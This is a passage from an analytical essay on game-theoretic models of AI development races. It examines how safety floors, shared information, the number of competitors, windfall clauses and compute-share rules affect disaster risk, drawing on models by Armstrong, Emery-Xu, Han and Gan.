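When capabilities are public and no minimum safety level is imposed, a leader that is Δ ahead of the runner-up chooses a safety level of Δ/e. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that the runner-up chooses (1 − e)Δ/e. This is exactly Δ below the leader's level, so the two have the same score, and the leader would lose the race if it took any more precautions. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses 0.2 and the runner-up 0.1. At full enmity (e = 1), the runner-up takes no precautions.

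The floor does its work on the runner-up. If nobody may go below f, the leader can safely go up to f + Δ, because the runner-up would have to break the law to overtake it. The leader can also still choose Δ/e, the level at which the runner-up would rather lose than take the risk needed to win. It picks whichever is higher:

s = the larger of Δ/e and f + Δ,

or 1 if that is lower.

A race with no luck has several equilibria when enmity is below 1. The runner-up is going to lose, so it can choose any safety level from zero to (1 − e)Δ/e, and the leader stays Δ above it. Armstrong and colleagues' solution is the safest of these equilibria. Emery-Xu and colleagues reached the same solution by adding luck, which leaves a single equilibrium, and then reducing the luck to zero. A floor of f rules out every equilibrium in which the runner-up is below f. If f is above (1 − e)Δ/e, the only equilibrium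 left has the runner-up at f and the leader at f + Δ.

Whether the floor raises the leader's safety depends on how close the race is. At e = 0.5 and f = 0.2, it does so only if the lead is smaller than 0.2. A leader that is 0.05 ahead increases its safety from 0.10 to 0.25, while one that is 0.3 ahead stays at 0.6. At e = 1, the floor always raises the leader's safety, by the full f until safety reaches 1. With a floor of 0.2, a leader that is 0.5 ahead moves from 0.5 to 0.7. Because its safety was already well above 0.2 without the floor, an observer would probably assume that the floor had no effect.

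The windfall clause works best in moderately close races and the safety floor in very close ones, which is a reason to use both. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.05, the clause alone raises the leader's safety from 0.10 to 0.16, less than the floor does. With a lead of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the clause helps a great deal and the floor adds nothing.

With e = 1 and μ = 1, the disaster risk is 1 − f − (1 − fⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1). When the floor f is low, fⁿ⁺¹ is tiny, so this is almost exactly the old curve, 1 − 1/(n + 1), moved down by f. Each added team still raises the risk by narrowing the leader's advantage, and the risk approaches 1 − f as the number of teams grows.

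### The three cases compared

The table shows the disaster risk with a safety floor of 0.2 when e = 1 and μ = 1. In the private case, the figures for two, three and five teams come from the formula 1 − f(fk)ⁿ⁻¹ − (1 − (fk)ⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1), which holds at these values of e and μ when fk < 1.

| Disaster risk (e = 1, μ = 1, f = 0.2) | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams | Flat from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
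| No information | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 5 teams |
| Private information | 0.629 | 0.724 | 0.795 | 0.800 | 6 teams |
| Public information | 0.469 | 0.550 | 0.633 | 0.709 | never |

Risk never exceeds 0.800, the ceiling of 1 − f, but the minimum safety level changes the effect of additional competitors differently depending on what information teams have. With no information, it only caps the risk at that ceiling. With private information, it also lowers the risk slightly when there are few teams. With public information, it lowers the risk by about 20 percentage points for any number of teams but doesn't change the effect of competition, so going from two teams to ten adds 24 points of risk with or without the minimum.

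Adding teams still raises the risk when information is public, but this is also the case with the lowest risk. Ten teams with public information are safer than five with either of the other kinds. A government that judged a minimum safety level by whether it stopped extra teams from adding risk would prefer the first two rows of the table, where risk stops rising only because every team has dropped to the legal minimum.

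### Does information still raise the risk?

In this example, the minimum safety level reverses the 2013 report's most surprising claim, that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Public information now gives the lowest risk in every column, whereas without the minimum it was never safer than having no information.

Knowing about its rivals helps a leader only if it can act on that knowledge. At full enmity, a leader that knows it is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of up to 0.3 without losing its lead when there is no floor, and up to 0.5 when the floor is 0.2. A team that doesn't know it is ahead can't use its lead this way, so it stays at the safety level that suits an average competitor.

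At e = 1 and μ = 1, a low floor is enough to cause the reversal. Public information becomes the safest case once f exceeds about 0.17 for two teams, 0.08 for three and 0.03 for five. This threshold is close to 1/(n(n + 1)), which is the difference in risk between the two cases without a floor.

Private information is also slightly safer than ignorance in one column. When five teams know nothing, they all stay at the floor and the risk is 80%. When each knows its own capability, those with capabilities above 0.8 choose slightly more safety than the floor requires, and the risk is 79.5%. The proof by Emery-Xu and colleagues that ignorance is never more dangerous than private information therefore does not carry over to races with a floor.

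Lower enmity weakens or removes the reversal. At e = 0.5, μ = 1 and the same floor, public information is safest only with five or more teams, and with five the margin is half a percentage point (59.5% against 60.0%). In the example from the previous section where capability mattered most (e = 0.5, μ = 4), two teams without any information choose total safety even without a floor. A floor of 0.2 lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.1% with private information and from 12.0% to 11.0% with public information, so the original order stands. No floor could reverse that order, because the risk without information is already zero.

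For hostile races, the order in which a government acts could matter. With three teams that know nothing about capabilities, and again e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk is 66.7%. A floor of 0.2 alone leaves the risk unchanged, while publishing everyone's capabilities alone raises it to 75.0%. Doing both lowers it to 55.0%. A government that planned to do both should start with the floor, because publishing capabilities first would raise the risk until the floor was in place.

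### If luck matters or the loser's safety counts

The results above assume that the highest score always wins. If luck also affects who wins, teams choose to be more careful on their own, so a given floor binds less often. With two states and no information, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for safety divides the earlier μ/(2e) by the probability that a state's capability plus luck lies between 0 and μ. At a decisiveness of 6, with e = 1 and μ = 1, that probability is about 0.77, and both states choose a safety level of 0.65 instead of 0.50. A floor of 0.6 would therefore bind in the race without luck but have no effect in this one.

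The public case changes even more. Suppose one state is 0.3 ahead, with the same decisiveness and full enmity. The equilibrium safety levels are about 0.46 for the leader and 0.26 for the runner-up, compared with 0.30 and zero without luck. A floor of 0.2, which would have added 0.2 to the leader's safety without luck, now has no effect because the runner-up already exceeds it. The large benefit in the bottom row of the table therefore applies to races where a small lead decides the outcome, which are also the races that most need a floor.

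Counting the loser's safety has the opposite effect. In the variant where overall safety is the average of both states' levels, two states with no information (e = 1, μ = 1, no luck) each choose a safety level of only 0.25, so a floor of 0.3 binds. It would not bind if only the winner's safety counted. The risk of disaster still cannot exceed 1 − f, because the average of two levels that both meet the floor also meets it. This limit would not hold if each state could cause a separate disaster.

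### A safer race attracts more teams

The minimum safety level raises every team's expected payoff, which makes the race more attractive to join. With no information and the entry cost of 0.03 used earlier (e = 1, μ = 1), a minimum of 0.2 raises the number of entrants from five to six. The sixth team doesn't increase the risk, which has already levelled off at 80% with five teams.

With public information, additional teams raise the risk. Suppose teams decide whether to enter before capabilities become known. Without a safety floor, five enter and the risk is 83.3%. A floor of 0.2 would reduce this to 63.3% if nobody else joined, but it also makes entry worthwhile for four more teams, and with nine the risk is 70.0%. The new entrants therefore cancel a third of the improvement. The size of this effect depends on the entry cost, which is invented here, but the direction does not, because making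 the race less dangerous also makes entering it more attractive.

Breaking up existing developers is riskier than adding new ones, even with the floor. In the earlier example of two teams split into four half-sized ones, a floor of 0.2 limits the no-information risk to 80% instead of 87.5%, preventing only a fifth of the increase from 50%. With public information, the risk rises from 46.9% to 70.0%, almost the same increase in percentage points as without a floor. An antitrust authority could not rely on a floor this low to make such a break-up safe.

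### Why the model cannot say how high the floor should be

Raising f lowers these percentages. At f = 0.5 the risk is at most 50%, and at f = 1 it is always zero, however many teams there are. Before capabilities are known, every firm does best at f = 1, where safety is total, because Bova and colleagues write each firm's expected payoff as a share of expected safety that depends only on n and e.

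The model produces this result because it leaves out nearly all the drawbacks of safety. A precaution lowers a team's score, but the score matters only relative to its rivals' scores. If a rule imposes the same precaution on everyone, all the scores fall together and no team is put at a disadvantage. The winner receives the same prize however long the race takes, and someone always finishes. The model also assumes that total safety is possible, whereas in reality a requirement that no developer could meet would be a ban.

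Total safety may no longer be best if precautions delay the technology and so reduce its value. Suppose that a success at safety level s is worth 1 − 0.8s instead of 1. The expected value is then s(1 − 0.8s), which peaks at about 0.31 when s is 0.625, compared with 0.20 at total safety. With a smaller reduction, the best safety level is higher, and total safety is best again if it reduces the prize by less than half. The number 0.8 is made up, and the 2013 model offers no way to find the right one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* takes a step toward finding it by including discounting, the lower value placed on later benefits, and by measuring it separately from the danger that labs impose on others and from the contest to be first.

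## Evolutionary models in which developers copy what succeeds

In the 2013 model, every team works out its best safety level before the race begins. Players in evolutionary game theory need much less foresight, since they see how others are doing and copy whoever earns more. Han's *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) traces the method to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price used it to study contests between animals. A payoff stands for reproductive success in biology and for visible success that others imitate when the players are companies.

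Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) applied the method to AI in *To regulate or not*. They model a population of 100 developers who race each other, two at a time in the basic version. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly that difference affects copying. At β = 0.1, a developer copies one that earns 10 more with 73% probability, and almost certainly copies one that earns 50 more. Occasionally, a developer also tries a strategy at random. The calculation gives the share of time that the population spends on each strategy in the long run. The number of competitors, n, still refers to the developers in a single race, not the population size.

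### The race

Finishing the race takes W steps. In each round, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs c and moves the developer forward one step. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward v steps, where v, the speed advantage, is greater than 1. The developers also share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, and developers that finish together split it.

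A developer that plays UNSAFE may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. The probability is pᵣ if it plays UNSAFE in every round and pᵣ/2 if it does so in half the rounds. In the basic version, a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk.

Han and colleagues compare three strategies. A developer can always play SAFE, always play UNSAFE, or be conditionally safe, which means it starts with SAFE and then copies its rival's move from the previous round.

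The table shows average payoffs per round for the first two strategies at pᵣ = 0.6, with values that Han and colleagues often use (c = 1, b = 4, v = 1.5, B = 10,000, W = 100).

| Payoff per round | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | 61.0 | 30.8 |

Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds. Each gets half the prize, which averages 50 per round, plus 1 from the market after paying for safety. An unsafe developer that faces a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, which averages 150 per round, plus 2.4 from the market. It has only a 40% chance of keeping these gains, so it can expect 61 per round. The developers face the same dilemma as Alpha and Beta, and both end up unsafe, earning 30.8 per round instead of 51.

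### Two thresholds

A race is short, in Han and colleagues' sense, if the prize far outweighs what developers earn along the way. The market and the cost of safety then hardly matter. Measured in units of B/W, two safe developers get 1/2 each and two unsafe developers get (1 − pᵣ)v/2 each. Developers therefore earn more if they are all safe when

pᵣ > 1 − 1/v.

Safety may still fail to spread above this threshold. A safe developer gets 1/2 against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets (1 − pᵣ)v against a safe one and (1 − pᵣ)v/2 against an unsafe one. In a population split evenly between the two, the safe developers are more successful only if 1/2 is greater than 3(1 − pᵣ)v/2, which means

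pᵣ > 1 − 1/(3v).

In a large population, whichever strategy does better when developers are evenly split between safe and unsafe is also more likely to spread from a single developer to all the others.

With v = 1.5, the thresholds for the probability of a setback are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range above 0.78 the compliance zone. Setbacks are so likely there that developers turn to safety without any rule. In the dilemma zone, between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe development spreads even though all developers would have higher payoffs if all were safe. Unsafe development also spreads in the innovation zone, below 0.33, but there it gives developers higher payoffs on average. A rule that enforces safety raises their payoffs only in the dilemma zone.

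Conditional safety doesn't move either threshold in a short race. A developer that starts with SAFE is behind an unsafe rival after one round, and copying the rival's speed afterwards doesn't let it catch up. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the predictions of a related model with a fourth strategy, which starts with UNSAFE and then copies its rival. In that model, when the maximum setback risk is 0.10, the most common strategy is to always play UNSAFE. At 0.60 it is the fourth strategy, and at 0.90 it is conditional safety.

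### Why imitators can abandon a safe equilibrium

Imitation can lead to worse results than calculation. In a short race, universal safety is a Nash equilibrium if pᵣ is above 1 − 1/(2v), which is 0.67 at v = 1.5. At pᵣ = 0.7, for example, developers in a safe population earn 51 per round and a lone unsafe one would earn 45.7, so a developer that calculated its payoffs would stay safe. But universal unsafe development is also an equilibrium, because a developer that switched to safety alone would cut its payoff per round from 23.1 to 0.6.

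In an evenly mixed population at this risk, unsafe developers earn 34.4 on average and safe ones 25.8, so imitators move towards UNSAFE. A safe population stays safe if only a few developers become unsafe, but once about a fifth are unsafe, they earn more than the safe ones and their strategy spreads. This suggests that when the risk is between 0.67 and 0.78, a temporary floor could have lasting benefits. It would make every developer safe, and they might stay safe long after it ended, until enough of them happened to switch to UNSAFE at once.

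These models assume a series of races whose results other developers can see. That assumption suits recurring competition over commercial products better than a single race to AGI, where there are no earlier winners to copy and a disaster might leave nobody to learn from it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that AGI would probably require results from several races at different speeds, which their model does not combine.

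### More developers in each race

The supporting information to the 2019 paper extends the game to n developers. If j of them are unsafe, those j finish first and split the prize, so each can expect (1 − pᵣ)v/j. Safe developers win a share only if all n are safe, in which case each gets 1/n of the prize.

The first threshold stays at 1 − 1/v, because adding developers divides the prize into smaller shares whether everyone is safe or everyone is unsafe. For the second threshold, Han and colleagues add up what each strategy earns across all possible mixes of safe and unsafe developers. An unsafe developer's total is (1 − pᵣ)vHₙ, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. A safe developer's total is just 1/n. Safety therefore spreads if

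pᵣ > 1 − 1/(vnHₙ).

For two developers, nHₙ is 3, which gives the earlier formula. The table shows how the thresholds change at v = 1.5.

| Setback risk above which ... | 2 developers | 3 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| developers earn more if all are safe | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| universal safety is a Nash equilibrium | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| safety spreads by imitation | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

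The dilemma zone, between the first and last rows, widens from 0.44 with two developers to 0.61 with five. Han and colleagues explain that a larger race is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. They also write that the compliance zone disappears, but under their formula a small one remains for any finite number of developers.

For a given pᵣ, adding developers makes risk jump, whereas in the 2013 model it rises gradually. At pᵣ = 0.85, two developers settle on safe development but three settle on unsafe development, which raises each developer's risk of a setback from roughly zero to 85%. Adding a fourth does not raise it further. At pᵣ = 0.6, even two developers are unsafe, so adding more makes no difference. With v = 1.5, more competitors therefore lead to more unsafe development only where cutting corners fails at least 78% of the time, because below that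 two developers are already unsafe.

### What a floor does when there are only two actions

Han and colleagues discuss regulation mainly in general terms, but the effect of a full safety floor follows from their payoffs. The floor removes the UNSAFE option, so every developer plays SAFE and the risk of a setback is zero for every n. This result depends on the game's assumption that SAFE carries no risk. If compliant development still failed 5% of the time, each developer's risk would be 5% for every n.

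The floor's effect on developers' payoffs depends on the zone. In units of B/W, the developers in a short race earn a combined total of 1 if they are all safe and (1 − pᵣ)v if they are all unsafe. When v = 1.5, a floor raises this total from 0.60 to 1 if pᵣ = 0.6, but lowers it by about a quarter, from 1.35 to 1, if pᵣ = 0.1. In the compliance zone, the floor has no effect because developers are safe without it.

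The minimum safety level helps over a wider range of setback risks when there are more developers. With two developers, it helps at risks from 0.33 to 0.78, and with five, from 0.33 to 0.94. At risks below 0.33, it lowers payoffs in both cases.

### The over-regulation argument

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, focus on the harmful range. They argue that penalizing all risk-taking would suppress beneficial innovation wherever pᵣ is below 1 − 1/v. To target penalties correctly, a regulator would need to know both the risk and the speed advantage in advance, but there are few data on either early in a technology's development. By the time the data exist, the technology may be too widespread to control. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge's 1980 description. Han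 and colleagues propose a binding safety commitment that developers are free to decline. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) examines penalties and rewards in the same game.

However, the over-regulation argument against a floor needs evidence that the risk, pᵣ, is probably low, and not just that it is unknown. Suppose v = 1.5 and a regulator considers every value of pᵣ from 0 to 1 equally likely. On average, a full floor would then raise the developers' combined payoff by 6% of what safe developers earn with two developers in each race, and by 19% with five. If the regulator instead knows that pᵣ is below 0.5 and considers every value in that range equally likely, the floor lowers the combined payoff by 12.5% on average, however many developers there are.

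It also depends on how the model values speed. Payoffs are averages per round, so a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time counts for 1.5 times as much. This is reasonable if the winner can immediately start another race for an equally large prize. In a single race, finishing early is usually worth much less. If cutting corners shortens a three-year race to two years and the interest rate is 5%, getting the prize a year earlier makes it worth about 5% more. Unsafe development then gives developers a higher payoff only if pᵣ is below about 0.05, compared with 0.33 in the original calculation.

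Another limitation is that "social welfare" in these models means the average payoff of the developers. The 2019 supporting information includes a version in which a setback also destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings. The thresholds for short races stay the same, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. But this version leaves out harm to people outside the race. If each setback harms outsiders D times as much as it harms the developer, the threshold below which a floor does harm becomes (1 − 1/v)/(1 + D). At v = 1.5, that is 0.17 if the outside harm equals the developer's loss, and 0.03 if it is nine times as large.

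Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, defend the focus on individual risk by noting that many severe AI risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users. They acknowledge that existing models leave out how users' trust affects development. The warning about over-regulation is reasonable for a product whose failures mostly hurt its maker, but for a catastrophe that hurts everyone, D is so large that the harmful range almost vanishes.

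### Long races

If the prize is very distant, income from the market matters more, and developers may become safer than is good for their payoffs. Suppose the usual values hold (c = 1, b = 4, v = 1.5) and a developer's unsafe work has a 50% chance of being discovered in each round, in which case it earns nothing that round. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round. At pᵣ = 0.2, two unsafe ones earn 1.2 each, so both would be better off if both took risks.

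Safe development still spreads, because a safe developer earns 1.8 against an unsafe rival, while the rival earns only 0.96. The safe developer gets the whole market whenever the rival's unsafe work comes to light. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases, for example by monitoring less. A full floor would change nothing at first, since the developers are already safe, but it would rule out this kind of encouragement.

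Part of the long-race result depends on who bears the setback risk. In the basic version, a conditionally safe developer that has started copying an unsafe rival bears none. Without monitoring, conditional safety can then resist unsafe development at any pᵣ above 0.25, although developers would earn more if all were unsafe whenever pᵣ is below 0.5. If a setback instead wipes out both developers' earnings, conditional safety can resist unsafe development only when pᵣ is above 0.5, where it no longer conflicts with higher earnings.

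Adding competitors has a different effect in long races, where it widens the range of pᵣ in which a floor can lower developers' payoffs, because they share one market but each pays the full cost of its own precautions. Without monitoring, developers earn more when all are safe than when all rush only if pᵣ is above nc/b. With c = 1 and b = 6, this threshold is 0.33 for two developers, 0.50 for three and 0.83 for five. With six, they would make no profit if all were safe. This assumes that the market stays the same size, although safer products might attract more customers.

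It is doubtful that the race to AGI counts as a long one. Han wrote in 2023 that AGI would probably take a very long time, but the 18-month race in the AI Futures Project scenario would count as short because its outcome matters far more than any revenue earned along the way.

### Unequal networks of developers

In the basic model, any developer can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers in networks instead. Each developer races against its neighbors one at a time, adds up its payoffs and sometimes copies a neighbor. When every developer has four or eight neighbors on a grid, the results hardly change.

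The results changed considerably in scale-free networks, where a few developers have many links and most have few. Unsafe development became less common in nearly all conditions, and the range of short races that needed regulation shrank but did not disappear.

This happened because hubs take part in more races and so have larger total payoffs. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the results again came close to those of the basic model. The likely mechanism is that neighbors copy a successful hub, which lowers the hub's payoff if it is unsafe. With the payoffs in the first table, an unsafe hub with 20 safe neighbors earns about 1,220 per round, but only 616 once they have all copied it. A safe hub whose neighbors have all copied it earns 1,020.

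Cimpeanu and colleagues also forced some developers to be safe in every round, starting with the hubs, the developers with the most links. In short races within the dilemma zone, a small number of safe hubs greatly reduced unsafe development among the rest. In the innovation zone, risk-taking declined more gradually. In long races, forcing only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, to be safe was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where risk-taking would have brought higher payoffs.

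A floor that covered only the best-connected developers might therefore achieve much of what a general floor would. This is less clear for the leading AI companies. If a handful of developers all compete with one another, each has the same number of links and there are no hubs. The simulations also provide little evidence about the effect of n, because a hub with 20 neighbors takes part in 20 separate two-developer races rather than one race among 21.

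### If safety is not a yes-or-no choice

Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge that they study only the "binary extremes of developer behaviour", whereas the 2013 model allows any level of safety in between. Because developers can choose only SAFE or UNSAFE in each round, an enforced minimum safety level must either require SAFE or have no effect, which makes over-regulation look more likely than it may be.

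One way to model a partial floor is to require precautions in half of the game's rounds. A developer that does only the minimum then has an average speed of 1.25 when v = 1.5, and its setback risk is pᵣ/2. At pᵣ = 0.3, which is in the innovation zone, developers who all do the minimum have a combined payoff of 1.06 in a short race, compared with 1.05 without a floor and 1.00 with a full one. The partial floor also cuts each developer's setback risk from 30% to 15%.

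Competition would keep developers at the enforced minimum safety level, because anyone who took more precautions would lose the race, so the risk would be 15% whether there were two developers or ten. Raising the minimum to full safety would eliminate this risk but reduce the developers' combined payoff by about 6%. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on how much a setback would harm everyone else.

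## When developers respond to a safety minimum by going faster

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more safety always means less speed, so a rule that raises safety also slows every team that has to change its behavior. A real rule may govern safety but not speed. For example, a law could require AI developers to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety research. A developer could offset this rule by taking that quarter from the computing power that serves its customers and also putting more into building stronger models.

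In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan puts numbers on this response.

### How computing power turns into risk

Each lab in Gan's model starts by devoting 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. The race begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that keeps the starting split takes 18 months to finish. Because computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research, the first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

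The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Keeping a model of a given capability in use adds to the hazard every month, and training a stronger model adds to it with each step, because nobody yet knows the new model's properties. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both sources of hazard. A year of this research at the 5% share cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. If the hazards over the whole race add up to H, the disaster risk is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% risk corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

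A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more time at that level. At 50% research, one more month of delay lowers H by about 0.11 through added knowledge and raises it by about 0.03 through added exposure. Gan calls the net reduction the value of a month, V, which here is 0.083, or 8.3% a month. In the baseline, V is higher when the labs are going faster.

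### The point at which a lab stops speeding up

Finishing a month sooner gives a lab its payoff earlier, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate. It also improves the lab's chance of winning Π, a prize for commercial leadership. Every lab that survives is also worth B, whether or not it wins the prize.

Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how strongly the contest rewards speed. At κ = 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If n labs are level, a small lead raises a lab's chance of winning by about κ(n − 1)/n² per month. As a fraction of the lab's expected payoff, this gain is worth κ(n − 1)π/n per month, where π = Π/(Π + nB) is the prize's share of everything the labs can earn together.

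The cost is that a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's payoff. But one lab's research accounts for only 1/n of the industry's hazard, so saving a month costs that lab V/n. The lab stops speeding up when V/n equals r + κ(n − 1)π/n. Multiplying both sides by n gives

V = nr + κ(n − 1)π.

Gan calls the right side the racing hurdle. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

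A single authority choosing one research share for all the labs would stop much sooner. It would count the whole hazard and ignore the prize, since one of the labs wins it at any speed. Its condition is V = r, or 0.25% a month, while the racing hurdle is 33 times as high.

### What more labs do without a higher minimum

Adding a lab raises both parts of the hurdle, because each lab is responsible for a smaller share of the hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from. The table gives Gan's results when Π is three times B.

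| | Racing hurdle | Research share | Length of race | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 labs | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common limit on research | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Risk stops rising once there are four labs, because labs that must spend 5% on safety cannot put more than 95% into research. The increase up to that point comes entirely from changes in the labs' behavior, since Gan sets the industry's total hazard so that it doesn't depend on the number of labs if their speed stays the same. Risk also rises with the number of labs in the calculated cases of a variant with a fixed hazard per lab.

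These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 75% risk for three labs is an input taken from the AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would put exactly half their computing power into research. The model calculates only the change from that starting point, and the change is sensitive to κ. If the contest rewards speed half as strongly, three labs put only 8% into research and the risk is 49%. If it rewards speed twice as strongly, they put 95% into research and the risk is 81%.

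### What a required safety share achieves

Gan also imposes higher safety shares on three racing labs. The last column of the next table is a new calculation, from the same equations, of the risk if the labs had obeyed the rule and left their research at 50%.

| Required safety share | Research share | Disaster risk | Risk without the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
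| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 45.9% |

The labs speed up because the racing hurdle has no safety term. With more safety research, a month of delay removes less danger, so V falls. At 50% research, a required share of 25% lowers V from 8.3% to about 6.3%. The hurdle stays at 8.3%, so every lab now gains by going faster. The race then takes slightly less than 16 months instead of 18, so the safety rule makes the dangerous technology arrive sooner.

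In both cases, however, the labs' response cancels only about a quarter of the risk reduction that the rule would otherwise have achieved. Gan finds a similar proportion, 26–34%, when safety research becomes more productive instead of larger. The 25% share still lowers the risk by 21 percentage points after the labs respond.

Much of the reason the safety minimum helps less than expected is how Gan models safety learning, not developers going faster. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns. Increasing the share of computing power devoted to safety fivefold therefore makes the labs learn only 1.6 times as fast.

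### Raising the minimum and adding labs

Gan varies the number of labs and the safety share separately, so the published results don't directly show whether a higher minimum changes the effect of the number of labs. In the next table, the top row and the three-lab column are Gan's results, and the other figures are new calculations using the same equations and baseline values.

| Disaster risk (research share) | 2 labs | 3 labs | 4 or 5 labs |
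|---|---|---|---|
| 5% safety share | 53% (11%) | 75% (50%) | 81% (95%) |
| 10% safety share | 47% (17%) | 67.5% (59%) | 73% (90%) |
| 25% safety share | 38% (34%) | 53.6% (75%) | 53.6% (75%) |

With a safety floor of 25% of computing power, three labs already put everything that remains into research. A fourth lab raises the hurdle, but the labs have no more computing power to respond with, so the risk stays the same. Going from two labs to three still adds about 15 points to the risk, compared with 22 under a 5% floor. A 10% floor lowers the risk for any number of labs but hardly changes how steeply it rises as labs are added. The floor would have to be close to half of all computing power for the risk to stay flat from two labs on.

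The curve flattens here because a large enough safety requirement uses up computing power that would otherwise go to research, which limits the labs' speed. But the labs reach that limit only after they have stopped serving customers altogether, which no company that depends on revenue would do. Gan's labs can do it because their payoff doesn't include customer revenue.

Suppose instead that every lab has to keep 45% of its computing power for customers. A 25% safety share then leaves at most 30% for research, and the risk falls to about 36% whether there are two labs or five. The labs would like to offset the rule but have no spare computing power to do so. The effect of a safety floor may therefore depend less on the floor itself than on whether the computing power it requires is taken from research or from customers.

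A more serious weakness is that Gan's labs do not choose their safety share. If they could, they would move computing power from customers to safety voluntarily, since customers contribute nothing to their payoff. The model can therefore be used to study how labs would adjust their speed if a 25% floor were binding, but not whether it would bind.

### Rules that act on speed

A common limit on research computing power, set at the level the labs would jointly prefer, lowers the risk to about 6%, or to 4.1% when combined with a 25% safety share. This limit restricts research to 0.06% of computing power, and the race takes almost six years. If the rule can delay the end of the race by at most 12 months, the best common limit is 7.7% and the risk is 47%.

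Milder limits are easier to compare with a safety floor. According to Gan, limiting all three labs to 10% research gives a risk of 52% with no increase in safety spending, which is slightly better than the 25% safety floor. Under this limit, the risk is also the same for any number of labs from two up, because even two labs would choose 11% if they were free to. A limit of 5% lowers the risk to 40%.

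Shrinking the prize can reduce the risk as much. If the prize falls from three times B to B, three labs choose 8.4% research and the risk falls to 48.7%. The windfall clause discussed earlier is one way to shrink the prize.

Open publication also removes the incentive to race. If every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, each lab's research would advance every lab equally, and no lab could get ahead. Gan shows that the labs would then stop at V = r, as under a common rule, so the stopping point would no longer depend on n. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model excludes.

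If only one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is only 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one of the rules that do not limit how fast developers go. It calls for four layers of oversight at each of the six signatories. The company sets up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An internal team makes sure that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator examines them, and an independent board committee oversees the results. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) called the commitment "morally binding". The accord sets no penalties, though Gan quotes its text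 as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. The audits can lower the risk only by increasing safety work or making it more productive, and in both cases the labs undo part of the reduction by going faster. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, since each lab would still choose its own speed.

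This conclusion follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. The labs in Gan's model can respond only by changing their research share, and the accord doesn't mention research shares. An auditor who found an alarming result might persuade a board to delay an AI model, but the equations don't include that possibility. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well the oversight works. The accord also doesn't specify an amount of safety spending, so the 25% row shows what a demanding rule could achieve and is not a forecast for the accord.

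The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could raise antitrust concerns. A joint limit on research would probably raise more, because it would be an agreement among competitors about how quickly to improve their products.

### A share of spending or a fixed amount

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power, so a 25% share for safety means the same amount of safety work per lab however many labs there are. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms instead divide a fixed pool of resources, and more of the pool goes to speed as the number of firms grows.

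A floor set as a share of spending would stop that shift toward speed once it binds. If every firm must spend 25% of its budget on safety, the industry cannot put more than 75% into speed, however many firms there are. But each firm's safety budget still shrinks as more firms divide the same total. A floor set as a fixed amount instead protects each firm's safety budget.

The next table uses invented numbers to compare the two. The industry has 100 units of resources, firms spend exactly the required minimum on safety, and a winner that has spent z units on safety causes a disaster with probability 10/(10 + z).

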